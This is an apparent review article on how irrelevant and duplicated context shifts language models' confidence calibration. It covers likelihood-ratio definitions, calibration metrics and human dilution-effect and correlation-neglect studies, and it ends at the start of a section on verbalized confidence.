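# Measuring how irrelevant and repeated context changes the calibration of language models

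## What counts as non-diagnostic context, and what calibration drift is

A language model writes text by predicting what comes next from the text it has been given and has written so far. This text is its context, which may hold a question, documents, search results or a long conversation. Researchers can obtain a confidence for each answer, which is a probability that the answer is correct. They can ask the model to state this number (verbalized confidence) or compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the answer (token-level confidence). A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct.

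Much of the text in a language model's context is irrelevant to the question or repeats what another document already established. Someone who has found the answer in one document has no reason to become surer after reading ten pages about something else, or the same document again. Yet uninformative details can make people's judgments less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Measuring whether language models' confidence drifts the same way, the opposite way, or not at all requires a definition of text that adds no evidence and a numerical measure of calibration.

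Many of the experiments use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program looks for documents before the model answers. In the formalization Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *NOVA*, a retriever takes a question and a collection of documents and returns a handful of passages. The model then uses the question and passages to produce an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. Retrieval lets a model answer questions that its training did not cover. But a retriever typically ranks passages by their resemblance to the question, which is only a rough guide to whether they answer it, and *MUDDLE* (2026) describes the retrieved set as "rarely clean". *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a significant fraction of retrieved passages were either unrelated to the question or related but inessential. Its check covered three sets of questions that require facts from several documents,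 with three retrieved passages per question.

### Diagnosticity as a likelihood ratio

The diagnosticity of a piece of information is the degree to which it should change someone's mind. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, take the usual definition from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that a given answer is correct and D the document. In odds form the theorem reads:

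P(H | D) / P(not-H | D) = ( P(H) / P(not-H) ) × ( P(D | H) / P(D | not-H) )

The left side is the odds on H after reading D. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the document if the answer is correct divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves both the odds and the probability unchanged.

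People easily forget that the ratio depends on both probabilities. In an experiment that Doherty and colleagues recount, Kern and Doherty (1982) told 65 advanced medical students that a patient had a rash, and that the probability of a rash with disease A is 0.84. The patient had either A or B, two equally common diseases, and the students could uncover one more number before making a diagnosis. To calculate the ratio, they needed the probability of a rash with disease B. Each student did two such problems, and 11 picked the right number both times. If the probability with B is 0.21, the ratio is 4 and the rash favors A, but if it is also 0.84, the ratio is 1 and the rash favors neither disease, even though it is common in A. Similarly, a passage full of names and dates that fit a model's answer may fit the rival answer just as well.

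Everything also depends on what the context already holds. The relevant ratio for a new document compares its probability under each answer given the earlier documents, and text is non-diagnostic when that ratio is 1. (With more than two candidate answers, it has to be 1 for every pair of them.) Suppose a question starts at even odds and the first document has a ratio of 4:

| Context | Odds on the answer | Probability |
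|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One document with ratio 4 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| The same document and an irrelevant one | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| The same document and a copy of it | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| The same document and a second, independent one with ratio 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

If the copy had come first, it would have had the ratio of 4 and the original would have added nothing, because once either is in the context, the other would read the same whichever answer is true. A reader who multiplies the odds by 4 again reaches 0.94 from a single document's evidence, and a third appearance of the text raises this to 0.98. Confidence inflation is the amount by which these probabilities exceed 0.80.

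Liu and colleagues turn the same reasoning into a rule they call noise invariance, under which a model's answer and confidence should be about the same with the irrelevant passages as without them. Researchers can test this by comparing two runs, without knowing the correct probability. Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratios for ordinary documents, but researchers can know them when they build the process that produces the evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) did this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using small artificial worlds in which two sources send three reports each.

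### Kinds of added text

The simplest case is an irrelevant document, such as a soup recipe next to a question about the year Abraham Lincoln was born. Text on the same subject as the question is harder to classify. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) separates off-topic documents from documents that are close to the question in meaning but lack the answer. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their "relevant" passages share an entity or a relation with the question but don't provide enough information to answer it. However, some passages that don't provide enough information to answer a question still contain some evidence about the answer.

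A passage on the same topic as a question can be evidence about the answer without stating it. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) contains an example, though the paper uses it for another purpose. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, its sample of a topical passage without the answer gives his eldest son's date of birth, August 1, 1843. This doesn't settle the question, but it rules out every year from the early 1830s onward. The likelihood ratio of the correct answer against 1840 is therefore very large, while against 1811 it is close to 1. The paper's filtering procedure would not catch this passage, because it removes only passages that contain the correct answer or logically imply it. A slight rise in confidence after reading topical text may therefore be legitimate, so the soup recipe makes for a cleaner test.

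Passages that support a wrong answer, which Liu and colleagues call counterfactual, do not count as non-diagnostic context because they are evidence, though misleading. A model that loses confidence when one is added to its context has not necessarily made a mistake.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of redundant document: verbatim reprints, edited copies (with a credit or a few lines removed) and rewrites, which put the same content into new words. Independent reports are based on separately gathered information. Copying is common in the material that retrievers search. Among 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, the paper's detector linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out the near-copies of many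 articles. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant. Of these, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 were articles shared among titles with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

A paraphrase of a document already in the context has a ratio of 1 if its writer used only the original. If the writer checked the story first or added a detail from elsewhere, the paraphrase adds some evidence. The wording is little help in telling these cases apart. When Metales and colleagues edited articles the way newspapers edit agency copy, their detector still linked 92% of them to the originals, but it linked none of the same articles after language models rewrote them.

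Reports can also be partly dependent, adding more evidence than a copy would but less than an independent report. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that base their stories on one wire report would give him more evidence than the second copy did, but less than two independent reports. Similarly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three AI agents with a common retrieval corpus or upstream tool may provide much less independent information than one would expect from three messages. In the artificial worlds of Shao and colleagues, three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as one to three independent reports, depending on how far they share their errors. Overlapping documents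 can therefore justify some increase in confidence, and an evaluator has to know how much before calling the rest inflation.

### When a failed search is evidence

It also matters how irrelevant text got into the context. If a search for supporting documents returns only soup recipes, the failed search may itself be evidence about the answer. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) proves from Bayes' theorem that if a certain kind of evidence is more likely to turn up when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, looking for it and not finding it lowers the hypothesis's probability. This requires that someone actually looked and that the reasoner takes into account everything else they know. For example, the absence of bear tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by, unless a friend staying there always covers the tracks up.

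A failed search lowers the probability that an answer is correct by more when the search is good. Suppose a retriever finds a supporting document for 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It then finds nothing for 40% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, so an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 and lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.31. If a poor retriever finds a document for 10% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the ratio is 0.95 and the probability falls only to 0.49.

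Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, approach the same question by considering how much the evidence covers. They ask whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the titles justifies a "no" if the phrase isn't in it. The top 20 results of a keyword search do not, and neither does a complete index of the main track alone. Models from three families often treated partial evidence as if it covered the whole question. In this scheme, the correct label for a partial search that doesn't find the phrase is "unknown". This is compatible with Stephens's conclusion, because a partial search can shift a probability a little without justifying a flat "no".

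The same is true of real search results. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares documents that five models retrieved for answerable and unanswerable questions. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also classified the documents. Depending on the model, 13% to 22% of the documents for unanswerable questions contained negative evidence (a reason to withhold an answer), compared with 4.7% to 8.3% for answerable questions. Within each model, the share was 2.6 to 3.3 times as high for unanswerable questions, so a document with negative evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favor of the question being unanswerable, even though the document contains no answer.

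Passages drawn at random without regard to the question are safe to use as non-diagnostic context, since no search has taken place and their ratio is 1. If an experimenter instead runs a real search and removes the gold document (the one that supports the correct answer), the remaining passages are less safe. They look like the results of a failed search, so some loss of confidence may be reasonable and noise invariance is too strict a requirement. Keeping the gold document in the context mostly avoids this problem, because the search has visibly succeeded.

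### Measures of calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's mean confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × | accₘ − confₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of ten percentage points across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

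The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. An answer at 0.80 confidence scores 0.04 if correct and 0.64 if wrong. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration, then analyze confidence and accuracy in turn because both contribute to it.

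AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence ranks the answers properly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence, c⁺, than the confidence c⁻ of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every answer and gets 75% of them right. Its ECE is zero, which is perfect. Its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.19, only somewhat better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 to every answer. AUROC also misses uniform shifts in confidence, which is particularly important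 when studying added context. If extra text raised every confidence by six points, AUROC would not change because the ranking of answers would stay the same.

### Splitting drift into confidence and accuracy

None of these measures gives the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition of overconfidence from psychology, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over a set of questions. This difference, called the calibration gap, is positive when a model is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident.

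Calibration drift is the change in calibration as context grows, and the gap makes it easy to take apart. Let c₀ and a₀ be mean confidence and accuracy before the extra text, and c₁ and a₁ the same quantities after it. Rearranging the terms gives:

(c₁ − a₁) − (c₀ − a₀) = (c₁ − c₀) − (a₁ − a₀)

The change in the gap equals the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy. Suppose irrelevant documents raise mean confidence from 0.80 to 0.86 and lower accuracy from 0.75 to 0.72. The gap grows by 0.09, from 0.05 to 0.14, with 0.06 coming from the rise in confidence and 0.03 from the drop in accuracy. If an evaluator published only the two gaps, readers couldn't tell whether confidence had risen or accuracy had fallen.

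Calibration can worsen even when average confidence barely changes. Liu and colleagues gave two models the gold passage alone, and then the gold passage with two passages supporting a wrong answer. Average confidence stayed about the same, but ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other, averaged over two question sets. The added passages were misleading rather than non-diagnostic, so this is not an example of confidence inflation. It does show why stable confidence is weak evidence of stable calibration unless accuracy is also measured.

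Inflated confidence can also make a model look better calibrated. An underconfident model that is right 75% of the time at a mean confidence of 0.60 has a gap of −0.15. If irrelevant text raises its confidence to 0.72 and accuracy holds, the gap shrinks to −0.03, even though the text provides no reason for higher confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models were consistently underconfident on some easy question sets and that overconfidence increased as questions became harder. Their confidence responded too little to difficulty. If added text makes a question harder to answer, this weak response could widen the gap even if the text had no direct effect on confidence.

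ECE alone would miss much of this because it ignores the direction of errors. A model that goes from nine points of underconfidence in every bin to nine points of overconfidence has an ECE of 0.09 both times. The signed gap shows the reversal, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If half of a model's answers have 0.90 confidence and 0.70 accuracy, and the other half have 0.60 confidence and 0.80 accuracy, the signed gap is zero while the ECE is 0.20. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore recommends using a signed error only alongside ECE.

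Opinions differ on how much the cancelling matters. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, found that the signed and unsigned errors were usually nearly the same size, because most models erred in one direction on almost all their predictions. This is less reassuring for language models if they are underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, because a mixed test set would then contain both errors. A theorem in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) implies that ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the gap, so any excess is a sign that errors are cancelling. *V-ECE* (2026) divides the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the whole, which lets an evaluator see whether added text has made a model overconfident on some questions while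 leaving it underconfident on others.

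## How uninformative details change human judgment

Psychologists have studied how people react to uninformative evidence since the 1970s, mostly with two kinds of task. In one, participants judge which box a sample of colored beads came from, and the experimenter can calculate the correct probability. In the other, participants predict something about a person from a short description, and the experimenter relies on other people's opinions to decide which details are irrelevant. With each kind of task, some studies have found the dilution effect and others have not.

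### Beads from two boxes

In *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015) describe one of the earliest demonstrations of the effect, by Shanteau (1975). One box of beads was 70% white and 30% red, and the other was 30% white and 70% red. The experimenter drew six beads from one box, putting each back before drawing the next, and got white, white, white, red, white, red. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the sample came from the mostly white box.

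Two white beads favor the mostly white box by a likelihood ratio of (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability of that box to 84.5%. Each later pair held one white and one red bead, and the probability of drawing such a pair is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 from either box. The likelihood ratio for each of these pairs is therefore 1, and the estimate should not change.

| Beads seen so far | Correct probability | Participants' mean estimate |
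|---|---|---|
| Two white | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| The same two, then one white and one red | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| The same four, then one white and one red | 84.5% | 60.6% |

Participants gave the two white beads too little weight to begin with, and the uninformative pairs then took them further from the correct answer.

Later experiments of this type have produced conflicting results. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) describes two in which the experimenters chose the sequence of draws in advance. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that non-diagnostic samples moved people's estimates toward 0.5. LaBella and Koehler (2004), by contrast, found that participants who revised their estimates one step at a time largely ignored neutral evidence, as Bayes' rule says they should.

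### Predictions about people

The best-known version of the effect comes from Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), who asked people to predict a student's grade point average (GPA), the mean of their course grades, usually on a scale up to 4.0. According to Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), participants drew strong conclusions from learning that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They moderated their predictions, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned details such as how many plants the student kept.

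Suppose that, among students who study the same amount, grades are unrelated to the number of plants they keep. Once we know how long a student studies, learning the number of plants doesn't change the probability of any GPA, so the best prediction stays the same. If people predict a different GPA after learning about the plants, their two predictions can't both be the best available. The diluted prediction could still be closer to the truth, because study time is an imperfect guide to grades and people may well read too much into it.

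These experiments depend on a pretest to identify uninformative facts, because there is no formula for whether, say, keeping plants predicts grades. Tetlock and Boettger modeled their pretest on the one Nisbett and colleagues had used. Forty-five students rated 50 facts for predicting grades and 54 for judging how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. They marked each fact as pointing one way, pointing the other way, or having no value. A fact counted as non-diagnostic only if at least 80% chose "no value". Fifteen students then judged the selected facts as a set, in case they were informative in combination.

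A further 40 raters considered whether the facts pointed to an average outcome. "Plays tennis three or four times a month" might suggest an ordinary student with ordinary grades, which would make it sensible to move a prediction toward the average. More than 80% of the raters still considered each fact uninformative. The pretest measures opinion, so it cannot show that cheerful students actually have the same grades as gloomy ones.

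In the main experiment, 160 undergraduates made both predictions. They were instructed to answer 3.0 for the GPA, or 6 on the 11-point scale for child abuse, if they had no useful information. Half expected to explain their impressions afterward in a recorded interview (the accountability condition), and the others were promised confidentiality. The table gives the mean distance of the predictions from those midpoints.

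| Information given | GPA, confidential | GPA, accountable | Abuse, confidential | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus contradicting facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Plus further supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts removed 45% of the distance for grades and 38% for child abuse when participants' answers were confidential, and 82% in both tasks when participants expected an interview. General caution does not explain the difference, because participants who expected an interview were no more moderate than the others when they had only diagnostic facts, and they made more extreme predictions when they had extra supporting facts.

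Their written comments suggest that they read too much into the irrelevant facts. One participant took the student's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful student must be superficial, and a third thought that playing tennis occasionally showed energy and therefore predicted good grades. Tetlock and Boettger also scored how many considerations each participant weighed and connected. Among people who had received irrelevant facts, those with more complex reasoning made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks). Adjusting for complexity weakened the effect of accountability but didn't remove it, so overinterpretation is probably only part of the cause.

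A much larger, preregistered study has since found no evidence of dilution in the grade task. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, gave 796 people either diagnostic information alone or the same information with irrelevant details, such as the student's description of himself as cheerful. By comparison, each of Tetlock and Boettger's averages comes from 20 people. Highhouse and colleagues conclude that the effect is less robust than psychologists have claimed. This seems right at least for grade predictions, and the old percentages should not be used as a benchmark for how much people dilute.

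### Similarity and typical details

Nisbett and colleagues explained their results by the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an outcome is by how closely a person resembles the typical person with that outcome. In Tversky's 1977 model of similarity, shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one has make them less similar. A student who studies three hours a week closely resembles the popular image of someone with poor grades. Tennis and houseplants are not part of that image, so mentioning them weakens the resemblance and makes poor grades seem less likely.

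If this is correct, an uninformative detail that suits the image should not dilute the prediction. Peters and Rothbart (2000) tested this in two experiments in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. The details weakened the prediction, had no effect on it or strengthened it, depending on how typical they were of the category. Peters and Rothbart conclude that the original study found dilution because its details happened to fit poorly.

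Similarity explains the bead results less well. A sample with four white beads out of six looks more like a box that is 70% white than a sample of two white beads does, but participants' estimates fell as the sample became more like the box.

### Averaging instead of adding

Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence adds to the log odds, and a neutral piece adds zero. If people average the evidence instead, a neutral piece counts as a middling value and pulls their judgment toward the middle.

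The bead estimates fit such a rule closely. Let w be the weight of the starting belief of 50%, and let each pair of beads have a weight of 1. Assume that people value two white beads at 100% and a mixed pair at 50%. After k mixed pairs, the estimate is:

estimate = (50w + 100 + 50k) / (w + 1 + k)

Setting w to 1.59 reproduces the first estimate, 69.3%. The formula then gives 63.9% and 60.9% for the next two, compared with participants' means of 64.0% and 60.6%. Three averages can't establish a theory, and the value of 100% is only an assumption, but the formula fits well for a rule with one adjustable number.

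Weak evidence for a conclusion that someone already has strong reason to accept should raise their belief if they add evidence together, but lower it if they average. Hotaling and colleagues give the example of a bank robbery trial in which a confident witness identifies the defendant. A second witness, who had a poor view, can say only that the robber was the same sex, height and race as the defendant. This testimony rules out many other people and should slightly strengthen the case, but people usually become less convinced of the defendant's guilt.

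Hotaling and colleagues asked nineteen students to decide whether a test face looked more like the head of the Jones family or the head of the Smith family. The researchers had blended the two men's faces in different proportions for the top and bottom halves, so each half provided weak, medium or strong evidence. Shifting the halves apart sideways increased dilution and moved participants' judgments further from optimal. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people combine the parts of a normal face automatically but have to combine separated parts deliberately. A model that mixes optimal combination with averaging accounted for the main results.

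Still, a drop in belief after weak evidence does not prove that people average. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes research in which people who received one weak reason to expect a Republican election victory, such as a newspaper endorsement, rated that outcome less likely than people who received no reason, whose mean rating was 64.8 out of 100. The researchers suggest that a weak cause distracts people from the other causes that could produce the same outcome. Averaging also cannot explain Peters and Rothbart's strongest result, because averaging in a truly neutral value should never make a prediction more extreme.

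### The assumption that people say relevant things

Another possibility is that the dilution effect is a rational response to the situation. People seldom mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, as the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out, so a participant may assume that the experimenter mentioned the tennis for a reason. Tetlock and Boettger raise this possibility as an objection to their own study.

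*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) tested this with favorable and unfavorable information about a product. Irrelevant information diluted the effect of both. The dilution disappeared when the experimenters gave participants reason to doubt that normal conversational rules applied. According to Madsen, Hahn and Vorms's *The dilution effect* (2017), the experimenters did this by warning participants that some of the information might not be relevant. This is hard to reconcile with Tetlock and Boettger's results, because Tetlock and Boettger had also told participants that they might not find the information useful.

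Madsen and colleagues tried to remove the experimenter as the source of information by using a murder case in which witnesses supplied the facts. The diagnostic testimony was that the defendant had threatened the victim several times, and the irrelevant testimony was that he took long strides and wore bright clothes. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief that he had committed the assault rose by 7.4 points among people who read only about the threats, but fell by 1.4 points among those who also read about his walk and clothes. When the same statements had no named source, belief rose by 9.3 and 4.8 points, respectively. They conclude that the effect is not conversational.

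The design does not support so strong a conclusion. Readers could still assume that somebody had a reason for calling a witness to testify about bright clothes. The irrelevant testimony also came from an unreliable witness, who might have cast doubt on the whole case, while the diagnostic testimony came from a reliable one. A second study, in which 100 participants estimated how a jury would react, included a version with the two witnesses swapped. The estimate fell from 71.6 to 63.8 when the unreliable witness supplied the irrelevant details, but did not change significantly when the reliable witness did. In the swapped version, however, the unreliable witness's report of the threats had already lowered belief from 64.2 to 56.1, so there was no increase for the irrelevant details to dilute.

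Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, compared two remedies for dilution in three experiments with 259 people. Instructing participants to distinguish diagnostic from non-diagnostic information did not reduce the effect. It disappeared only when they removed the non-diagnostic items before making a judgment. Someone who has just classified a detail as irrelevant should no longer suppose that the experimenter meant it as a clue, so Kemmelmeier takes the result as evidence against the conversational account. The result suggests that irrelevant details change people's impression of the person they are judging even after they recognize those details as irrelevant.

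### Guesses about missing evidence

In all these explanations, the irrelevant details cause the error. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) question this in *A dilution effect without dilution*. They ran five experiments in which each judgment had an objectively correct answer. As usual, participants judged diagnostic evidence to be stronger alone than when it was combined with something non-diagnostic. But they judged the combination fairly accurately and overestimated the diagnostic evidence alone. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reports the same pattern in a task where people judged the likelihood ratios of simple images.

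The proposed cause is that people make assumptions about features they haven't seen. Suppose an image has two features, and the visible one has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of a category. A participant might assume that the hidden feature also favors that category, with a ratio of 2, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. When the participant learns that the hidden feature is neutral, the odds fall to 4 to 1 and the probability to 0.80, which is correct. This drop looks like dilution, but it corrects an earlier overestimate.

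An experiment that only compares the two judgments can't detect this. It also needs the exact posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives when the process that generated the evidence is fully known. The exact posterior can be calculated for Shanteau's beads, and there the error goes the other way. Participants' estimate from the diagnostic beads was too low (69.3% instead of 84.5%), and adding neutral beads lowered it further. Guesses about missing evidence therefore don't explain dilution in the beads, though they may well explain it in Sanborn and colleagues' images.

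### Clues that reset beliefs to 0.5

Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment puts the known probabilities of a bead task into a story. The 379 participants stated a probability in each of ten rounds and earned more for accuracy. In the story, one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Each round had a 45% chance of a clue naming the culprit, a 30% chance of one naming the other suspect, and a 25% chance of one naming neither. The researchers told participants these probabilities and that the uninformative clues were equally likely whoever was guilty.

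A second group got the same story and informative clues, but saw a plain message that there was no new information in place of each uninformative clue. A third group worked on an equivalent urn problem, in which white balls were uninformative.

| After an uninformative round | Story with irrelevant clues | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often participants changed their stated belief | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
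| Mean size of the change | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| Participants whose answers best fit a rule that resets to 0.5 | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

In the messages group, which serves as a control, participants had explicitly learned nothing but still changed their answers more than 60% of the time, so asking people again is enough to cause some change. These changes were small. With irrelevant clues, the average change was nearly three times as large, and many participants went to exactly 0.5, even from beliefs far from it.

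Each clue naming a suspect has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. If the clues have named one suspect four more times than the other, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the probability of guilt is 0.84. A participant who resets to 0.5 after an irrelevant clue discards all of this evidence. One more clue against the same suspect then raises the probability to only 0.60, when it should be 0.88. Participants seemed to reset in this way. In the story condition, their next answers differed by an average of 18.9 percentage points, in the direction of the reset, from what they would have given by returning to their earlier belief. Their answers were on average 3.8 points from the answer that Bayes' rule gives when starting at 0.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

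This finding affects how to interpret the older experiments, most of which report averages. If everyone starts at 0.80 and one person in three resets to 0.50, the mean falls to 0.70, as if each person had diluted a little, even though two-thirds followed Bayes' rule exactly. The finding also adds a difficulty for the conversational account, because participants knew from the instructions that these clues favored neither suspect.

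### Confidence that grows with the amount of information

A separate line of research finds that people become more confident as they learn more, whether or not they become more accurate. In the classic example, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (Oskamp, 1965), 32 judges, some of them clinical psychologists, read a patient's case history in four installments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated their chance of being right. Mean confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, where guessing would give 20%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from 7 to 25 percentage points.

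*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information relevant to a judgment. In one study, people with expert knowledge of college football predicted the results of games (described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues attribute the larger rise in confidence to a limit on how much information people can use well, which people do not allow for when they judge how sure to be.

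Extra information can even make judgments worse. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, yet they still believed the names improved their predictions. A team's name is relevant to a game, but it may lead fans to weigh loyalties and reputations over better evidence.

Professionals' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* reports a correlation of 0.15 between the two and finds the relationship weakest when clinicians make repeated judgments. Oskamp's judges did this, answering the same questions four times.

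How the experimenter asks about confidence can reverse the result. In a 1986 experiment, people gave a range that they were 90% sure contained an unknown quantity. Their ranges were too narrow, which is the usual sign of overconfidence, but widened as people received more information. Predictions also improved, and overconfidence declined. When people rate an answer they have chosen, they may look for reasons that it is right, but estimating a range may prompt them to think about how they could be wrong.

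### Counting repeated evidence again

Repeated evidence usually pushes people toward more extreme beliefs because they treat sources that share information as independent. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people double-count repeated information by asking them to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. Some participants saw four independent signals. Others saw one signal directly, along with three averages that each combined it with one of the remaining signals. Suppose the signals are 20, 8, 10 and 10, which have a mean of 12. The second group would see 20, 14, 15 and 15. They could work out the original signals with simple arithmetic, so both groups have the same information and should give the same estimate. But many participants just averaged the numbers on the screen,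 which in this example gives 16 because the 20 is included in all four.

With written sources, the same neglect produces what Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) called the illusion of consensus. In four experiments, people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports all relied on one primary source as when each relied on a different one. This happened even when participants had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. Evidently, knowing the principle did not make them apply it, much as labeling details as irrelevant did not help Kemmelmeier's participants.

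People also rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even when nobody presented the earlier appearance as evidence. This is called the illusory truth effect.

People underuse evidence when irrelevant details surround it and overuse it when it appears twice, even though an irrelevant detail and a copy both have a likelihood ratio of 1. The averaging formula for the beads implies both errors. A mixed pair enters the average at 50% and lowers the estimate from 69.3% to 63.9%. If participants instead saw a record of the same two white beads again and counted it as a new pair, it would enter at 100% and raise the estimate to 77.9%. Under this rule, text that adds no information can still move the estimate toward the probability it seems to indicate.

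### Extremity and confidence are different measurements

Dilution and growing confidence are compatible, because the experiments behind them usually measure different things. Dilution experiments measure how extreme a prediction is, such as how far a predicted GPA lies from 3.0. Oskamp and Tsai and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own answers, which can rise as predictions become less extreme. Someone who lowers a prediction from 3.6 to 3.3 after reading about tennis and cheerfulness may feel that they now know the student better, and be surer of 3.3 than they were of 3.6. In Oskamp's task, the judges could not move their answers toward an average, because they had to choose one of five answers and then say how sure they were.

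When there are only two possible answers and people state the probability of one of them, that probability is also their confidence in that answer. Someone who estimates a 69% chance that the beads came from the mostly white box is 69% confident in that answer. Shanteau's participants therefore lost confidence as they saw more uninformative beads.

Confidence also fell in two experiments that measured it separately. Tetlock and Boettger's participants rated their confidence in their GPA predictions. The mean rating was 5.13 among those given only diagnostic or supporting facts, and 3.99 among those also given irrelevant or contradicting ones. Each mean combines two groups, so the contradicting facts may account for some of the difference.

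In *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024) asked 47 participants to decide whether a flickering grid contained more blue or more orange pixels, and to rate their confidence. Up to half of the grid was made up of white pixels, which were irrelevant to the question. In one version, the researchers added white pixels without removing any colored ones, and the share of high-confidence answers fell from 59% with no white pixels to 31% when half were white. The participants also became less able to tell which color was in the majority, so at least part of their loss of confidence was justified.

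The type of added information probably matters as much as the measurement. Oskamp's judges were reading more about the patient they were answering questions about, so they could reasonably expect each installment to help, whereas white pixels give no hint about whether blue or orange is ahead. Other uninformative changes can raise confidence without looking like evidence. Kohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Busey and colleagues (2000) in which brightening a photograph between study and test made people more confident that they recognized the face, but no more accurate.

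## How confidence is read out of a language model

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in an answer by asking the model how confident it is, calculating confidence from the model's probabilities, or repeating the question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. These methods often give different results for the same answer, and added text can change the result of each one even when it provides no evidence about the answer.

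### Asking for a number

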